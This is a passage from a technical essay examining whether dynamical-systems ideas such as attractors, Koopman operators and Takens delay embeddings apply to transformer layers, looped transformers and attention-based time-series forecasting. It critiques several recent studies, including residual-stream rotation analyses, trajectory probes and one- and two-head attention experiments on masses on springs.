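The form of the equation proves little by itself, because any list of vectors satisfies "next equals current plus difference". The analogy has content only if the steps are small and neighbouring layers do similar things, so that $f_\ell$ changes gradually with depth. Even then, the steps can behave differently from the equation they approximate. For small swings of the one-metre pendulum, the equation keeps the size of the swing constant, but each Euler step of length $\tau$ multiplies it by $\sqrt{1+\Omega^2\tau^2}$. With $\tau = 0.1$ seconds the factor is about 1.048, so after 32 steps, the number of layers in Llama 3.1 8B, the simulated swing is about four and a half times too wide.

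### Where the analogy fails

A standard transformer is not autonomous across layers, because each layer has its own weights. Adding the layer number to the state always restores a fixed rule, which maps $(h, \ell)$ to $(h + f_\ell(h), \ell + 1)$. But the layer number only increases, so no state of this enlarged system can recur, and it has no fixed points or periodic orbits.

A pass through the network is also short. Attractors and Lyapunov exponents describe long-run behavior, but a pass through Llama 3.1 8B ends after 32 layers, and there are no weights for continuing beyond them.

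The vector at one position is also not a complete state, because a transformer, unlike a residual network, maps a whole set of token vectors at once, as *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) points out. The smallest complete state is the stack of vectors at all positions up to the current one. For a text of 1,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, that is about four million numbers. Earlier positions influence later ones but are not influenced by them. This resembles the driver and response in Stark's theorems, except that his driver follows the same rule at every step.

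Finally, we can read all of these numbers directly, so we don't need to reconstruct them. If someone recorded only one coordinate, before each attention step and each MLP step, and treated the readings as a delay vector, it would have at most 64 entries. By the $k > 2D$ rule, that is enough only for sets of dimension below 32. The rule also assumes a fixed update, which the network doesn't have.

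The residual stream across layers is a sequence of points in a high-dimensional space. Even without a differential equation governing it, the sequence may be worth studying as a description of what the network does.

### Rotations and recoveries in Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts made the most direct measurements of this path. They ran 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each, before every attention step and before every MLP step. This gave 64 vectors per passage, each made up of 4,096 numbers that they call units. Most units kept their sign as depth increased, and the distance between successive vectors grew, most steeply in the last third of the network.

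They also found that a unit's values at neighbouring half-layers correlate strongly across passages, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. Addition alone would produce much of this continuity, though they present it as surprising because nothing in the architecture obviously singles out individual coordinates. If a layer adds something uncorrelated with a unit's existing value, with a standard deviation $r$ times as large, the correlation between old and new values is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which is still 0.8 when $r = 0.75$, a substantial change.

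For their best-known result, the researchers plotted each unit's activation against its gradient (its rate of change with depth) and added up the turns in the resulting path. The units averaged 10.74 full rotations over the 64 half-layers, or about one every three layers. When they shuffled the layer order 1,000 times for each unit, the average was about zero. They describe the motion as characteristic of *unstable periodic orbits*, which are closed loops of states. A system that starts exactly on such a loop retraces it forever, but one that starts slightly off it moves away.

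A plot of an activation against its gradient can show rotation without an orbit. The point is in the upper half of the plot and moves right while the activation rises, then is in the lower half and moves left while it falls. Any quantity that rises and falls smoothly, such as a smoothed wheat price, will therefore move clockwise when plotted this way. If the activation is $\sin(\omega\ell)$, its gradient is $\omega\cos(\omega\ell)$, and the point traces an ellipse once per oscillation.

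The shuffled control can't rule this out, because shuffling destroys every kind of smoothness along with any orbit. It also destroys the regular alternation between attention steps and MLP steps, which make larger changes in the data. It is unclear from the description of the control whether each activation kept its original gradient when it moved. If it did, the average had to be zero for any series, since every shuffled order is as likely as its reverse and reversing a path reverses its turns. A more informative control would use random series that are as smooth as the real ones, or would shuffle whole layers while keeping each attention step next to its MLP step.

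The rotations show that unit activations rise and fall several times through the network. This is a finding about how layers write to the residual stream, but it doesn't imply "unstable periodic orbits". A single unit is one of 4,096 coordinates, each layer applies a different rule, and the spirals often widen with depth, so the path doesn't return to where it began.

The perturbation tests are more interesting because they involve an intervention. Fernando and Guitchounts found the plane in which the trajectories vary most and laid a grid over it, typically ten by ten points. They replaced the stream at a chosen layer with the vector for each grid point and followed it for the next 12 half-layers. The stream tended to move back towards its original path after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended up far from it after replacements at layers 0 and 31.

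Fernando and Guitchounts interpret the recoveries as self-correction, "akin to a pseudo-attractor". At most, the test shows that some stretches of the network bring different vectors closer together in two dimensions, for the one prompt they used. An attractor would require this to continue indefinitely. If the replacement affected only the last position, a simpler explanation is that attention copied some information about the text back in from earlier positions. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such jumps may be a poor guide to how the model responds to subtler changes.

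### One linear map for all layers

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, come closer to testing whether the layers share an update rule. Koopman theory replaces a nonlinear rule for states with a linear rule for functions of states. If $F$ takes each state $x$ to the next, the *Koopman operator* $\mathcal{K}$ takes any measurement $g$ to the measurement one step later:

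$$(\mathcal{K}g)(x) = g(F(x)).$$

This is linear in $g$ however complicated $F$ is, but the space of all measurements has infinitely many dimensions. A common approximation, *dynamic mode decomposition*, uses only the coordinates of the state as measurements and finds the matrix $A$ that minimises the total squared error in $h_{\ell+1} \approx A h_\ell$.

Kayal and Dashti ran 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, through Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers. For each subject, they fitted one matrix of rank 100 to all the layer transitions together. Given the true vector at one layer, the matrices predicted the next with an average relative error of 0.184. On their measure of fit, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting a vector of zeros, the matrices scored about 0.99 for most of the network, but only −0.04 on the first transition and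 0.73 on the last.

A score of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems that the middle layers nearly all apply the same linear map, because each layer changes the stream only a little, so predicting no change also works well. On the five subjects where Kayal and Dashti made this comparison, predicting no change had an error of 0.245, against 0.190 for the fitted matrix. The shared map therefore removes about 22% of the error. They report the comparison only as an average over depth, so it is unclear how much of the 0.99 comes from the stream changing little between layers. Their errors also don't accumulate, because every prediction starts from the true vector. A nonlinear version of the method did much worse, with an error of 0.64 at best. That is more than twice the error of predicting no change, so the result is better evidence about that version than about whether the layers are linear.

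The 50 most important directions of each matrix were a good signature of the subject. Signatures from two separate halves of a subject's questions matched each other 97% of the time, against 2% by chance. For 72% of subjects, the most similar other signature belonged to a subject in the same broad category, such as the humanities, against 24% by chance. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not test the obvious alternative, the average vector at a single layer, which might identify subjects just as well.

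### Does the path beat a single-layer probe?

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from the activations at one layer. It doesn't use changes across layers, so it is a natural baseline for any method meant to use the trajectory.

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question followed by one candidate answer, and recorded the *displacements* between consecutive layers, $h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, at every token. They then used a small recurrent network to classify the answer as correct or incorrect from this sequence. They reasoned that subtraction cancels whatever stays constant between layers, including much of the information about specific words, which might otherwise mislead a classifier on new material.

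They trained each classifier on one benchmark and tested it on eight others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the displacement reader averaged higher than a middle-layer probe for all eight choices of training set in their main table. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the displacement reader averaged 79.3% on the other benchmarks, while the probe averaged 70.5%. But over half of that gap comes from an odd result on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where the displacement reader scored 96.9% without training on them but only 85.1% after training on them. Without BoolQ, the gap shrinks from 8.8 points to about 4.2.

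The comparison also isn't between motion and position alone. The probe is linear and gets one vector, while its rival is nonlinear and gets every token at every layer. Damirchi and colleagues ran several controls that help to separate these differences:

- **Raw vectors in place of displacements.** With the same recurrent network, raw vectors averaged 83.6% on unseen benchmarks after training on ARC-Challenge, which is better than displacements. The two were level after ARC-Easy, and displacements won by 7 points after OpenBookQA.
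- **No order.** A network that pooled the displacements without regard to their order lost between 4 and 6 points.
- **One token, all layers.** This is the closest test of a path across layers. It scored 73.7% after ARC-Challenge and 76.1% after ARC-Easy, against 70.5% and 71.0% for the probe.

Simple properties of the path were much less useful. The same team tried speed, acceleration, curvature and total length, choosing the rules with knowledge of the right answers. Speed did best, but no property worked consistently across benchmarks, and the results were even less consistent on Qwen2.5-14B.

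*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, from August 2026, repeats the comparison with a stronger probe, whose layer the researchers chose using held-out data, and most of the displacement reader's advantage disappears. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each method ranked the correct answer first, averaged over eight reasoning benchmarks and three choices of training set.

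| Model | Single-layer probe | Displacements only | Displacements and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.8 | 68.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.1 | 71.6 | 82.2 |

The last column is for the study's own method, which adds two limited descriptions of where the stream is. One assigns the state at the end of the answer to one of 128 regions. The other keeps the direction of the vector, without its length, at six layers. The study argues that motion alone doesn't determine the computation, because the same change can mean different things from different starting points. The same is true of a pendulum. Its velocity in the state space is $(\omega, -\tfrac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta)$, which is the same at 30 degrees from the bottom as at 150 degrees, where the pendulum is nearly upside down, if $\omega$ is the same. The pendulum's later motion from these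 two positions is very different.

The combined method beats the probe by 8 to 14 points, but much of the gain seems to come from direction. The researchers built a variant that scores each part separately. On ARC-Challenge, the direction reader alone got 73.2% and the motion reader got 59.4%. On VitaminC, a fact-checking benchmark, motion did better, with 60.3% against 53.1% for direction. Reading several layers is evidently better than reading one, but these results don't require the layers to form a trajectory in any sense beyond coming in order.

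### Tokens as interacting particles

The mathematical work avoids several of these problems by changing the model. Geshkovski and colleagues treat the whole set of token vectors as the state and represent each vector as a particle on a sphere, because transformers regularly rescale their vectors. In their simplest version, particle $i$ moves according to

$$\dot x_i = P_{x_i}\!\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta\langle x_i, x_j\rangle}\, x_j\right), \qquad Z_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\beta\langle x_i, x_k\rangle}.$$

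The exponentials are attention weights, and $\beta$ sets how sharply they increase as two particles point in more similar directions. The projection $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the motion that would take the particle off the sphere.

With two particles the result is easy to work out. Let $\gamma$ be the cosine of the angle between them. The equation then reduces to

$$\dot\gamma = \frac{2(1-\gamma^2)}{1 + e^{\beta(1-\gamma)}}.$$

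The right-hand side is positive unless the particles coincide or point in opposite directions, so they move toward each other until they merge. But the approach can be extremely slow, because when the particles are at right angles, each one's weight on the other falls from one half at $\beta = 0$ to about 1 in 8,100 at $\beta = 9$.

In three or more dimensions, all the particles also eventually merge into one, for any $\beta$ and almost every starting arrangement. In simulations, they quickly form a few clusters, which then merge much more slowly. Geshkovski and colleagues suggest that real networks operate in this intermediate stage, which they cannot yet explain theoretically. To support the comparison with real networks, they use ALBERT, an older language model that reuses the same weights at every layer. Its token vectors became steadily more alike over 24 layers, and more so when the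 researchers extended it to 48.

This is a proper dynamical system, with an attractor and a fixed rule, but it gets the fixed rule by leaving out most of a modern language model. It has no MLP and only one attention head, and its query, key and value matrices are the identity at every depth. Every token also attends to every other, including later ones. Some of the theorems allow more general query and key matrices, but they still exclude the MLP. *SympFormer* (2026) likewise assumes shared weights and keeps only the attention update when it passes to continuous depth. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) replaces the sphere with an ellipsoid, but still has a single attention head. The long-run result, in which all tokens merge, is also of limited use for understanding language models, since the differences between tokens would be lost.

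*On Transformer Dynamics* (Latifi Jebelli, 2026) restores the restriction that only earlier tokens can influence a token, and allows particles to move on any smooth curved space. Its theorem concerns which patterns of attention a single fixed *interaction law* can produce. An interaction law gives the push that a particle at one point exerts on a particle at another. A finite family of parameters suffices for any pattern up to a given size. The number of parameters needed depends on how many shared "hubs" the pattern requires. For example, if three tokens all influence the same four others, one hub can handle all twelve connections.

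Latifi Jebelli offers this as an explanation for why transformers have separate key and query matrices, but notes that standard attention is only analogous to the construction. The paper does not consider stacked layers or the MLP. Its result concerns the range of forces that attention can exert and does not predict where any particle will go.

### Looped transformers

Some transformers do apply the same rule repeatedly. A *looped* or *recurrent-depth* transformer passes the stream through one block of layers many times, whereas a standard model uses a stack of different layers. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) traces the design to the Universal Transformer of 2019 and lists ALBERT as an early related model. Recent language models use it to do more computation on a problem without writing out longer reasoning.

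Let $x_t$ be the vectors at all positions after $t$ loops, and let $e$ be the processed input text, which many of these models feed in again on every loop. Then

$$x_{t+1} = S(x_t, e),$$

where $S$ is the shared block. For a given text, $e$ is constant, so the system is autonomous. Its state is complete, and it can run for as long as anyone likes. A fixed point is a state with $x^* = S(x^*, e)$, and periodic orbits have their usual meaning too.

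In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for fixed points in four such models. They ran each model for 128 loops on 256 maths word problems and measured how far the states on earlier loops were from the final state. Huginn-0125, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to looping all settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

The vectors can keep changing inside a block even when the whole block has reached a fixed point. Suppose the block has two layers, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and that $B_2(B_1(x)) = x$. Then $y = B_1(x)$ satisfies $B_1(B_2(y)) = y$, so $y$ is a fixed point of the loop that starts between the layers. The stream alternates between $x$ and $y$. Blayney and colleagues found such cycles in the three models that settled, with each layer's attention pattern nearly the same on every loop.

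Feeding the input back in appears to be important for stability. Without its nonlinear part, the update is $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Be$, which converges if every eigenvalue of $A$ has absolute value below 1. Without the repeated input, $A$ is the identity and nothing shrinks. In three converted models, the largest absolute eigenvalue was between 0.45 and 0.52, so a disturbance would roughly halve on each loop. No design tested on untrained 12-layer networks was stable without the repeated input, and the arrangement of rescaling steps that Ouro uses remained unstable even with it.

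After convergence, further loops barely change the state, and *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) uses this to save computation in training and use. But a fixed point is of little interest for reconstruction, because once a loop has settled, every reading at a given layer is the same as the last, and a delay vector contains no more information than a single reading.

Orbits would offer more to reconstruct than fixed points. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reports that Geiping and colleagues (2025) and later researchers observed states that circled in several dimensions or drifted steadily in one direction, particularly on tokens that needed more computation. Blayney and colleagues found that such behaviour was rare and that the vast majority of tokens reached a fixed point. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether loops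 carry out a hidden chain of reasoning steps.

An apparent orbit may also be a slow approach to a fixed point. A pair of complex eigenvalues with absolute value 0.99 makes the state spiral inwards so slowly that the spiral still has over a quarter of its original size after the model has run 128 loops. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* leaves open whether the circling helps the computation or only delays its end. Running the model for longer would distinguish a lasting orbit from a fading spiral. To find out whether the model uses the motion, researchers would have to damp it and see whether the answers get worse.

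## Is attention a delay embedding?

When a transformer forecasts a signal from its last $n$ readings, its context window is a delay vector. If Takens' theorem or one of its successors holds for the source of the signal, it holds for this window before the model computes anything. It also holds for the input to any other method that starts from the same $n$ readings, including linear regression. Ostrow and colleagues are right to view transformers as delay embeddings in this weak sense, but that reveals nothing specific about attention.

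Attention compresses the window. A one-layer model forecasts from a single vector, the residual stream at the latest position, and earlier readings can influence that vector only through attention. Compression can merge states that produced different windows, and it can't separate states that produced the same one. So the question is whether the compression is one-to-one on the windows that the source produces. This set has no more dimensions than the source's attractor, however long the window is. Duthé and colleagues similarly note that Takens' theorem guarantees that the delays contain enough information to recover the state, but not that this information survives compression into a vector of a chosen size.

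### How many coordinates one head can pass on

Consider a signal with one number per reading, and a model with one layer and one attention head. In the set-up that Duthé and colleagues use, the model multiplies each reading $y_i$ by a fixed row of weights $W_{\text{emb}}$ to get its token vector. Let $\alpha_i$ be the attention weight that the latest position gives to reading $i$. These weights are positive and add up to one. The head multiplies every token vector by a value matrix $W_V$ and takes the weighted average:

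$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, W_{\text{emb}} W_V = \bar y\; W_{\text{emb}} W_V, \qquad \bar y = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i.$$

The model then adds this to the latest token vector. If $y$ is the latest reading, the residual stream becomes

$$h = y\, W_{\text{emb}} + \bar y\; W_{\text{emb}} W_V.$$

Both $W_{\text{emb}}$ and $W_{\text{emb}}W_V$ are constant once training ends, so $h$ lies in the plane that these two vectors span. Two numbers, the latest reading and one weighted average, therefore determine $h$, whether the stream has 3 entries or 4,096. Each additional head adds one more average, so $H$ heads give at most $H+1$ coordinates, or $m(H+1)$ if each reading consists of $m$ numbers. This count is calculated from Duthé and colleagues' equations, but they do not report it.

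Two coordinates are enough for the filmed pendulum, and the average of the current and earlier readings can replace the earlier reading as the second coordinate. With equal weights, a pendulum now at 0.10 radians has an average of 0.075 if it is rising from 0.05 and 0.125 if it is falling from 0.15.

Two coordinates are too few for the Lorenz attractor. A smooth embedding preserves dimension, and a set with dimension slightly above 2 doesn't fit in a plane. One head of this kind therefore can't embed the attractor, regardless of model width, window length or training quality. Two heads give three coordinates, which is more than $D$, and four heads give five, which is more than $2D$. But the theorems behind those thresholds assume fixed weights, so they don't establish here that two heads separate almost all states or that four separate all of them.

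### Fixed filters and changing weights

If the attention weights were constant, each average would be a filtered reading, and the theorem on filtered delay vectors would apply to the $H+1$ coordinates. Forecasting methods with constant weights are widely used. In *Time Series Forecasting Through the Lens of Dynamics*, Brachet et al. (2026) describe one such family, LTSF-Linear, as roughly a discrete-time delay dynamical system, and note that the first transformers adapted for forecasting performed worse than it did.

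Attention weights depend on the readings. Without positional encoding, which is extra information about where each reading comes in the window, the weights in the model above are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{c\,y\,y_i}}{\sum_j e^{c\,y\,y_j}},$$

where the number $c$ summarises the query and key matrices. This can make the compression fail where a constant filter would succeed. Suppose that there are two readings, that $c = 1$ and that the latest reading is 1. An earlier reading of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.38, and the average is 0.81. An earlier reading of −1.5 gets a weight of only 0.08, and the average is again 0.81. The head has mapped two quite different histories to nearly the same point, because it ignores the second reading more strongly than the first. A constant positive weight on the earlier reading could never do this.

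Whether this failure happens in practice depends on the source. The pendulum's successive angles are close together, so the average still increases steadily with the earlier reading. No general theorem rules the failure out, so the filtered-delay theorem is a useful guide to attention but not a guarantee.

### Putting the delays in order

The formula for $\alpha_i$ also shows that, without positional encoding, swapping two older readings leaves a head's average unchanged. This matters less for smooth signals, because losing the order confuses two states of the source only when they produce the same older readings in different orders. Over a short window, for example, the older angles of a pendulum are all lower than the latest one if it is rising and all higher if it is falling.

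Duthé and colleagues found that positional encoding improved forecasts for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system that settles into a repeating cycle, but gave no systematic benefit in their two fluid and reaction–diffusion examples. On the oscillator, models without positional encoding weighted all the readings almost equally, while models with it learned a separate weight for each delay, which is much closer to a filter.

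Positional encoding can also remove the limit of two coordinates. In the usual arrangement, the model adds a learned vector $p_i$ to the token vector at position $i$, and the head's output gains a term

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i\, W_V.$$

This term records where the head is attending. Because the weights depend on the readings, it also carries information about the readings themselves. The score that the latest position assigns to reading $i$ has the form $a\,y_i + b_i$, where $a$ and $b_i$ depend only on the latest reading and on trained parameters. If $n$ is the latest position, then

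$$\log\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_n} = a\,(y_i - y_n) + b_i - b_n.$$

Anyone who knows the latest reading and the attention weights can solve this for every other reading, unless $a = 0$. A stream with at least $n+1$ entries can store the latest reading, the average and the $n-1$ independent weights separately. So one head can in principle preserve the entire delay vector if the model is wide enough. But training may never find such a solution, and it would be fragile, because recovering a reading from the logarithm of a very small weight amplifies any error in that weight.

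Ostrow and colleagues instead add the position vectors only when computing the attention weights, and leave them out of the vectors that the head averages. The head can then distinguish the delays, but the extra term disappears. The researchers report that this didn't hurt performance and that it improved the reconstructions of the attractor, even though the version with the extra term could in theory preserve more.

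Their model also departs from the count because it rescales each token vector before attention, and rescaling is nonlinear. If a reading $y$ has token vector $y\,w + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are fixed vectors, the rescaled vectors for all possible readings lie on a curve in one plane instead of on a line. Each head can then pass on up to two numbers instead of one.

The limit rises quickly with more layers. Even without an MLP or positional encoding, a second layer keeps every coordinate from the first and adds one average per head for each of them. The maximum after $L$ layers is therefore $(H+1)^L$, if the width and window length allow it. An MLP between layers removes this limit. Language models have many layers and heads, and they look up token vectors in a table instead of multiplying a number by fixed weights, so the limit does not usefully restrict them. It matters mainly for the one-layer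 models in which researchers have looked for delay embeddings.

In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) studied transformers with two layers of one head each and concluded that these models first perform a delay embedding of the context and then forecast from it. They cite Duthé and colleagues' study as a theoretical result showing that single-layer transformers can implement adaptive delay embedding, which somewhat overstates it. Duthé and colleagues interpret attention as delay embedding and support this with experiments on small models, but they don't prove that the map to the compressed vector is one-to-one.

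### One mass on a spring

Duthé and colleagues' simplest experiment tests a different limitation of attention. A mass of 1 kilogram on a spring starts 10 millimetres from its resting position and oscillates with light damping. The model sees the displacement 25 times per second and has to forecast the next value from the last two. The researchers removed the MLP and the residual connection, so the forecast is just the head's weighted average multiplied by a number $v$, apart from a constant that comes from the positional encoding:

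$$\hat x_{t+1} = v\,(\alpha_{\text{now}}\, x_t + \alpha_{\text{before}}\, x_{t-1}) + \text{constant}.$$

The true system obeys an equation of the same form, known as an *autoregression* because it computes each value from earlier values of the same signal. For a mass with damping rate $\gamma$ and angular frequency $\omega$, measured at intervals of $\tau$, the exact update is

$$x_{t+1} = 2e^{-\gamma\tau}\cos(\omega\tau)\; x_t \;-\; e^{-2\gamma\tau}\, x_{t-1}.$$

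Because attention weights are positive, both coefficients in the forecast must have the same sign as $v$. The exact coefficients only sometimes meet this condition. With $\gamma = 0.25$ per second and $\tau = 0.04$ seconds, the two springs that Duthé and colleagues tested have the following values.

| Stiffness (N/m) | Frequency (Hz) | Readings per cycle | Coefficient of $x_t$ | Coefficient of $x_{t-1}$ | Result with one head |
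|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.12 | 3.5 | −0.428 | −0.980 | Succeeds |
| 500 | 3.56 | 7.0 | +1.240 | −0.980 | Fails |

(For the stiffer spring, Duthé and colleagues print −0.4352 as the first coefficient, while the formula gives −0.4283. The difference has no effect on the argument.)

With the stiffer spring, the head can match the exact update by setting $v$ to about −1.41 and putting 30% of its attention on the latest reading and 70% on the one before. The trained model reproduced the oscillation and its frequency. With the softer spring, no value of $v$ works. The trained model's forecasts still oscillated, but they were too smooth, and their spectrum had no clear peak at 3.56 Hz.

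Duthé and colleagues describe a single head as a smoothing filter that can handle monotonic or overdamped motion but not resonance. From the formula, the limit seems to depend instead on whether the two coefficients have the same sign. The second is always negative, and the first changes sign at exactly four readings per cycle. If the camera took 12 readings per second instead of 25, both coefficients for the softer spring would be negative and one head could follow it. At 50 readings per second, one head could no longer follow the stiffer spring. Whether one head can follow a given mass and spring therefore depends on the sampling rate, and more frequent readings make the task harder. One head can't match heavily damped motion exactly either. That motion is a sum of two decaying exponentials, which shrink by factors $r_1$ and $r_2$ at each step, and the exact coefficients, $r_1 + r_2$ and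 $-r_1 r_2$, again have opposite signs.

A second head solves the problem. Any list of positive and negative coefficients is the difference between two lists of positive ones, so one head can supply the positive part and the other the negative part, for a window of any length. Duthé and colleagues trained a two-head model on the softer spring, and it reproduced the motion. The heads' output weights were 1.087 and −1.244, which have opposite signs as expected. But if the attention weights were constant, the coefficient of $x_t$ could not exceed 1.087, and the exact update needs 1.240. Either the attention weights change with the readings to make up the shortfall, or the printed numbers omit a scaling factor.

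Restoring the residual connection would also work, even with one head. The forecast could then be $2.22\,x_t$ minus 1.96 times the plain average of the two readings, which equals $1.24\,x_t - 0.98\,x_{t-1}$. Ordinary transformers have this connection, but Duthé and colleagues left it out to isolate what attention does alone. The sign constraint is a property of softmax, but they are right to call the one-head failure a boundary case that doesn't carry over to practical models.

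Even the bare single head could follow the softer spring if it had four readings to work with. Skipping every other reading is equivalent to measuring half as often, so the exact update can also be written as

$$x_{t+1} = -0.424\, x_{t-1} - 0.961\, x_{t-3}.$$

Both coefficients are negative. A head with positional encoding could place nearly all its attention on these two readings. Its attention weights would then determine the delay, which is a familiar problem in delay embedding.

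None of this shows whether attention recovers the state. In the one-mass test the head outputs one number, the forecast, while the state consists of two numbers, displacement and velocity. The output is not an embedding of the state even when the forecast is perfect, and the state is still available only in the window. For recovering a state, the signs don't matter anyway. If a model keeps both the latest reading and a weighted average with known weights, subtraction gives back the earlier reading:

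$$x_{t-1} = \frac{\bar x - \alpha_{\text{now}}\, x_t}{\alpha_{\text{before}}}.$$

### Two masses seen through one

The next experiment is closer to a test of reconstruction because it hides part of the system. Two masses hang in a chain, with one spring joining the first mass to a fixed point and another joining the two masses. The system has four state variables, a displacement and a velocity for each mass, and it vibrates at two frequencies at once. When Duthé and colleagues gave the model both displacements at four successive times, it found both frequencies. They then gave it data from only the first mass.

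In the revised version of their paper, the model fails with three readings of that one displacement and succeeds with four. (The original version of December 2025 reported failure with four and success with eight.) Duthé and colleagues present the result as analogous to delay embedding, since a longer history makes up for the missing measurement. But four is the number that Kalman's rank condition gives for a linear system with four state variables, while Takens' theorem would guarantee success only with nine readings. The experiment therefore supports the older and simpler theory of linear observability, and doesn't test anything specific to Takens.

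It is also worth asking why one head could manage at all, given the sign constraint. The exact update for this system needs four coefficients. If Duthé and colleagues took 25 readings per second, as they did with the single mass, the coefficients from the latest reading to the oldest are

$$-0.067, \quad +0.003, \quad -0.125, \quad -0.942.$$

Three of the coefficients are negative and the fourth is almost zero, so a single head can come very close to the exact forecast. At 50 readings per second, the coefficients would be about 2.55, −3.29, 2.50 and −0.97. Four readings would still determine the state, but because the signs are mixed, one head without a residual connection could not use them to compute the exact forecast. So success with four readings depends on a suitable sampling rate as well as on the rank condition. This check is approximate, because the masses and springs that Duthé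 and colleagues list give a lower frequency of 3.26 Hz, while they print 4.1 Hz.

The original version's failure with four readings is harder to explain. The rank condition implies that four readings contained enough information, so the cause must be the model, its training or some difference in the set-up. Since a longer window allows many exact updates, as in the example with skipped readings, eight readings may have given the model more ways to satisfy the sign constraint.

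### The time-delayed transformer

Alcalde, Widhalm and Yılmaz (2026), in *Time-Delayed Transformers for Data-Driven Modeling of Low-Dimensional Dynamics*, approach the same connection from the other side. They begin with a classical delay method and modify it until it becomes a small transformer. The classical method is *time-delayed dynamic mode decomposition*, which extends the fitted linear map of ordinary dynamic mode decomposition to a window of past measurements:

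$$w_n \approx A_{n-1} w_{n-1} + \cdots + A_1 w_1 + A_0 w_0.$$

Each delay has its own constant matrix, whose entries can have any sign. In the time-delayed transformer, an attention-weighted term takes the place of each product:

$$w_n \approx w_{n-1} + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \alpha_k\, V\, \mathrm{FF}(w_k,\, k/n).$$

FF is a small nonlinear network and $V$ is the value matrix. Because all delays share the same network, the number of parameters doesn't grow with the window, whereas in the linear method it does. The fraction $k/n$ appended to each measurement is the positional encoding. Without it, the shared network would treat a given value the same way at every delay.

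Unlike a standard transformer, this design places the feedforward network before attention. This avoids the sign constraint, because before the head averages the readings, the network can reverse a reading's sign depending on its position. The network also makes the input to attention nonlinear, so the count of two coordinates doesn't apply. But the model outputs only the change from one measurement to the next, which is a single number for a scalar signal. As in the spring experiments, the delay vector in the window remains the only full record of the state.

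Alcalde and colleagues first tested both methods on a pure sine wave with 50 readings per cycle and a window of two. The exact coefficients are 1.984 and −1, which a bare softmax head cannot represent. The linear method had an error of about $10^{-13}$. The time-delayed transformer followed the wave but drifted out of phase, with an error of 0.048. It can represent coefficients with the right signs, so this error comes from approximating a linear rule with a trained nonlinear network.

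The linear method also forecast the lift on an aircraft wing section hit by a gust more accurately than the transformer when tested at steeper angles than any in training. Its lowest error was 0.025, against 0.039 for the transformer. Alcalde and colleagues attribute this to the nearly linear response, which makes a more flexible model more likely to overfit.

The advantage reversed on the Lorenz system, where the models saw one variable at intervals of 0.16 time units. Neither method worked with a window of one reading. With three, the linear method soon settled to a constant, while the transformer switched between the two wings about as often as the real system, averaging 28.1 switches per run against 28.6. Its number of switches varied far more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 16.6 against 3.9. Three readings are more than the attractor's dimension but fewer than the five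 needed to separate every state.

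## Do trained transformers recover hidden variables from time series?

A long enough window of readings contains the state of the system that produced them, but a trained model may discard part of that information while computing a forecast. Researchers can check this with simulated systems, where they know the values of the variables that the model never received and can look for them in its internal vectors.

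### One noisy coordinate of the Lorenz system

Ostrow and colleagues ran the first direct test. They simulated 2,000 trajectories of the Lorenz system, kept 500 readings of $x$ from each at intervals of 0.01 time units, and added random noise with variance 0.1. They then trained small networks to predict the next reading. Some had a single attention layer. The others had a *linear recurrent unit*, which carries a running vector $s$ from step to step:

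$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the current input and $A$ and $B$ stay fixed after training. The vectors had 10, 25, 50 or 100 entries, and the researchers trained about 25 networks of each type at each width.

The hidden variables $y$ and $z$ differ in how hard they are to recover. The first Lorenz equation, $\dot x = \sigma(y-x)$ with $\sigma = 10$, gives $y = x + \dot x/10$. Without noise, two successive readings give a good estimate, $y \approx 11x_t - 10x_{t-1}$. With noise, this formula has a typical error of about 4.7 (if the noise is in the units of the equations), so a network has to combine many more readings.

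The second equation gives $z = \rho - (\dot y + y)/x$, so recovering $z$ takes a further derivative and a division. No weighted sum of $x$ readings correlates with $z$, because the Lorenz system's symmetry means that, for a given $z$, the sum takes any value and its negative equally often. A linear decoder can therefore recover $z$ only if the network has already transformed the readings nonlinearly.

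Ostrow and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear decoders to predict $y$ and $z$ from the output of the attention or recurrent layer. They also measured *neighbour overlap*, the fraction of a state's 20 nearest neighbours in the Lorenz state space that are also among its 20 nearest neighbours in the network's vectors. The overlap is high when the map between the two spaces keeps neighbourhoods together. Finally, they measured *conditional variance*, which is how much the signal differs over the next ten steps between moments when the network's vectors are nearly the same. This variance should be low if the vector determines the signal's future.

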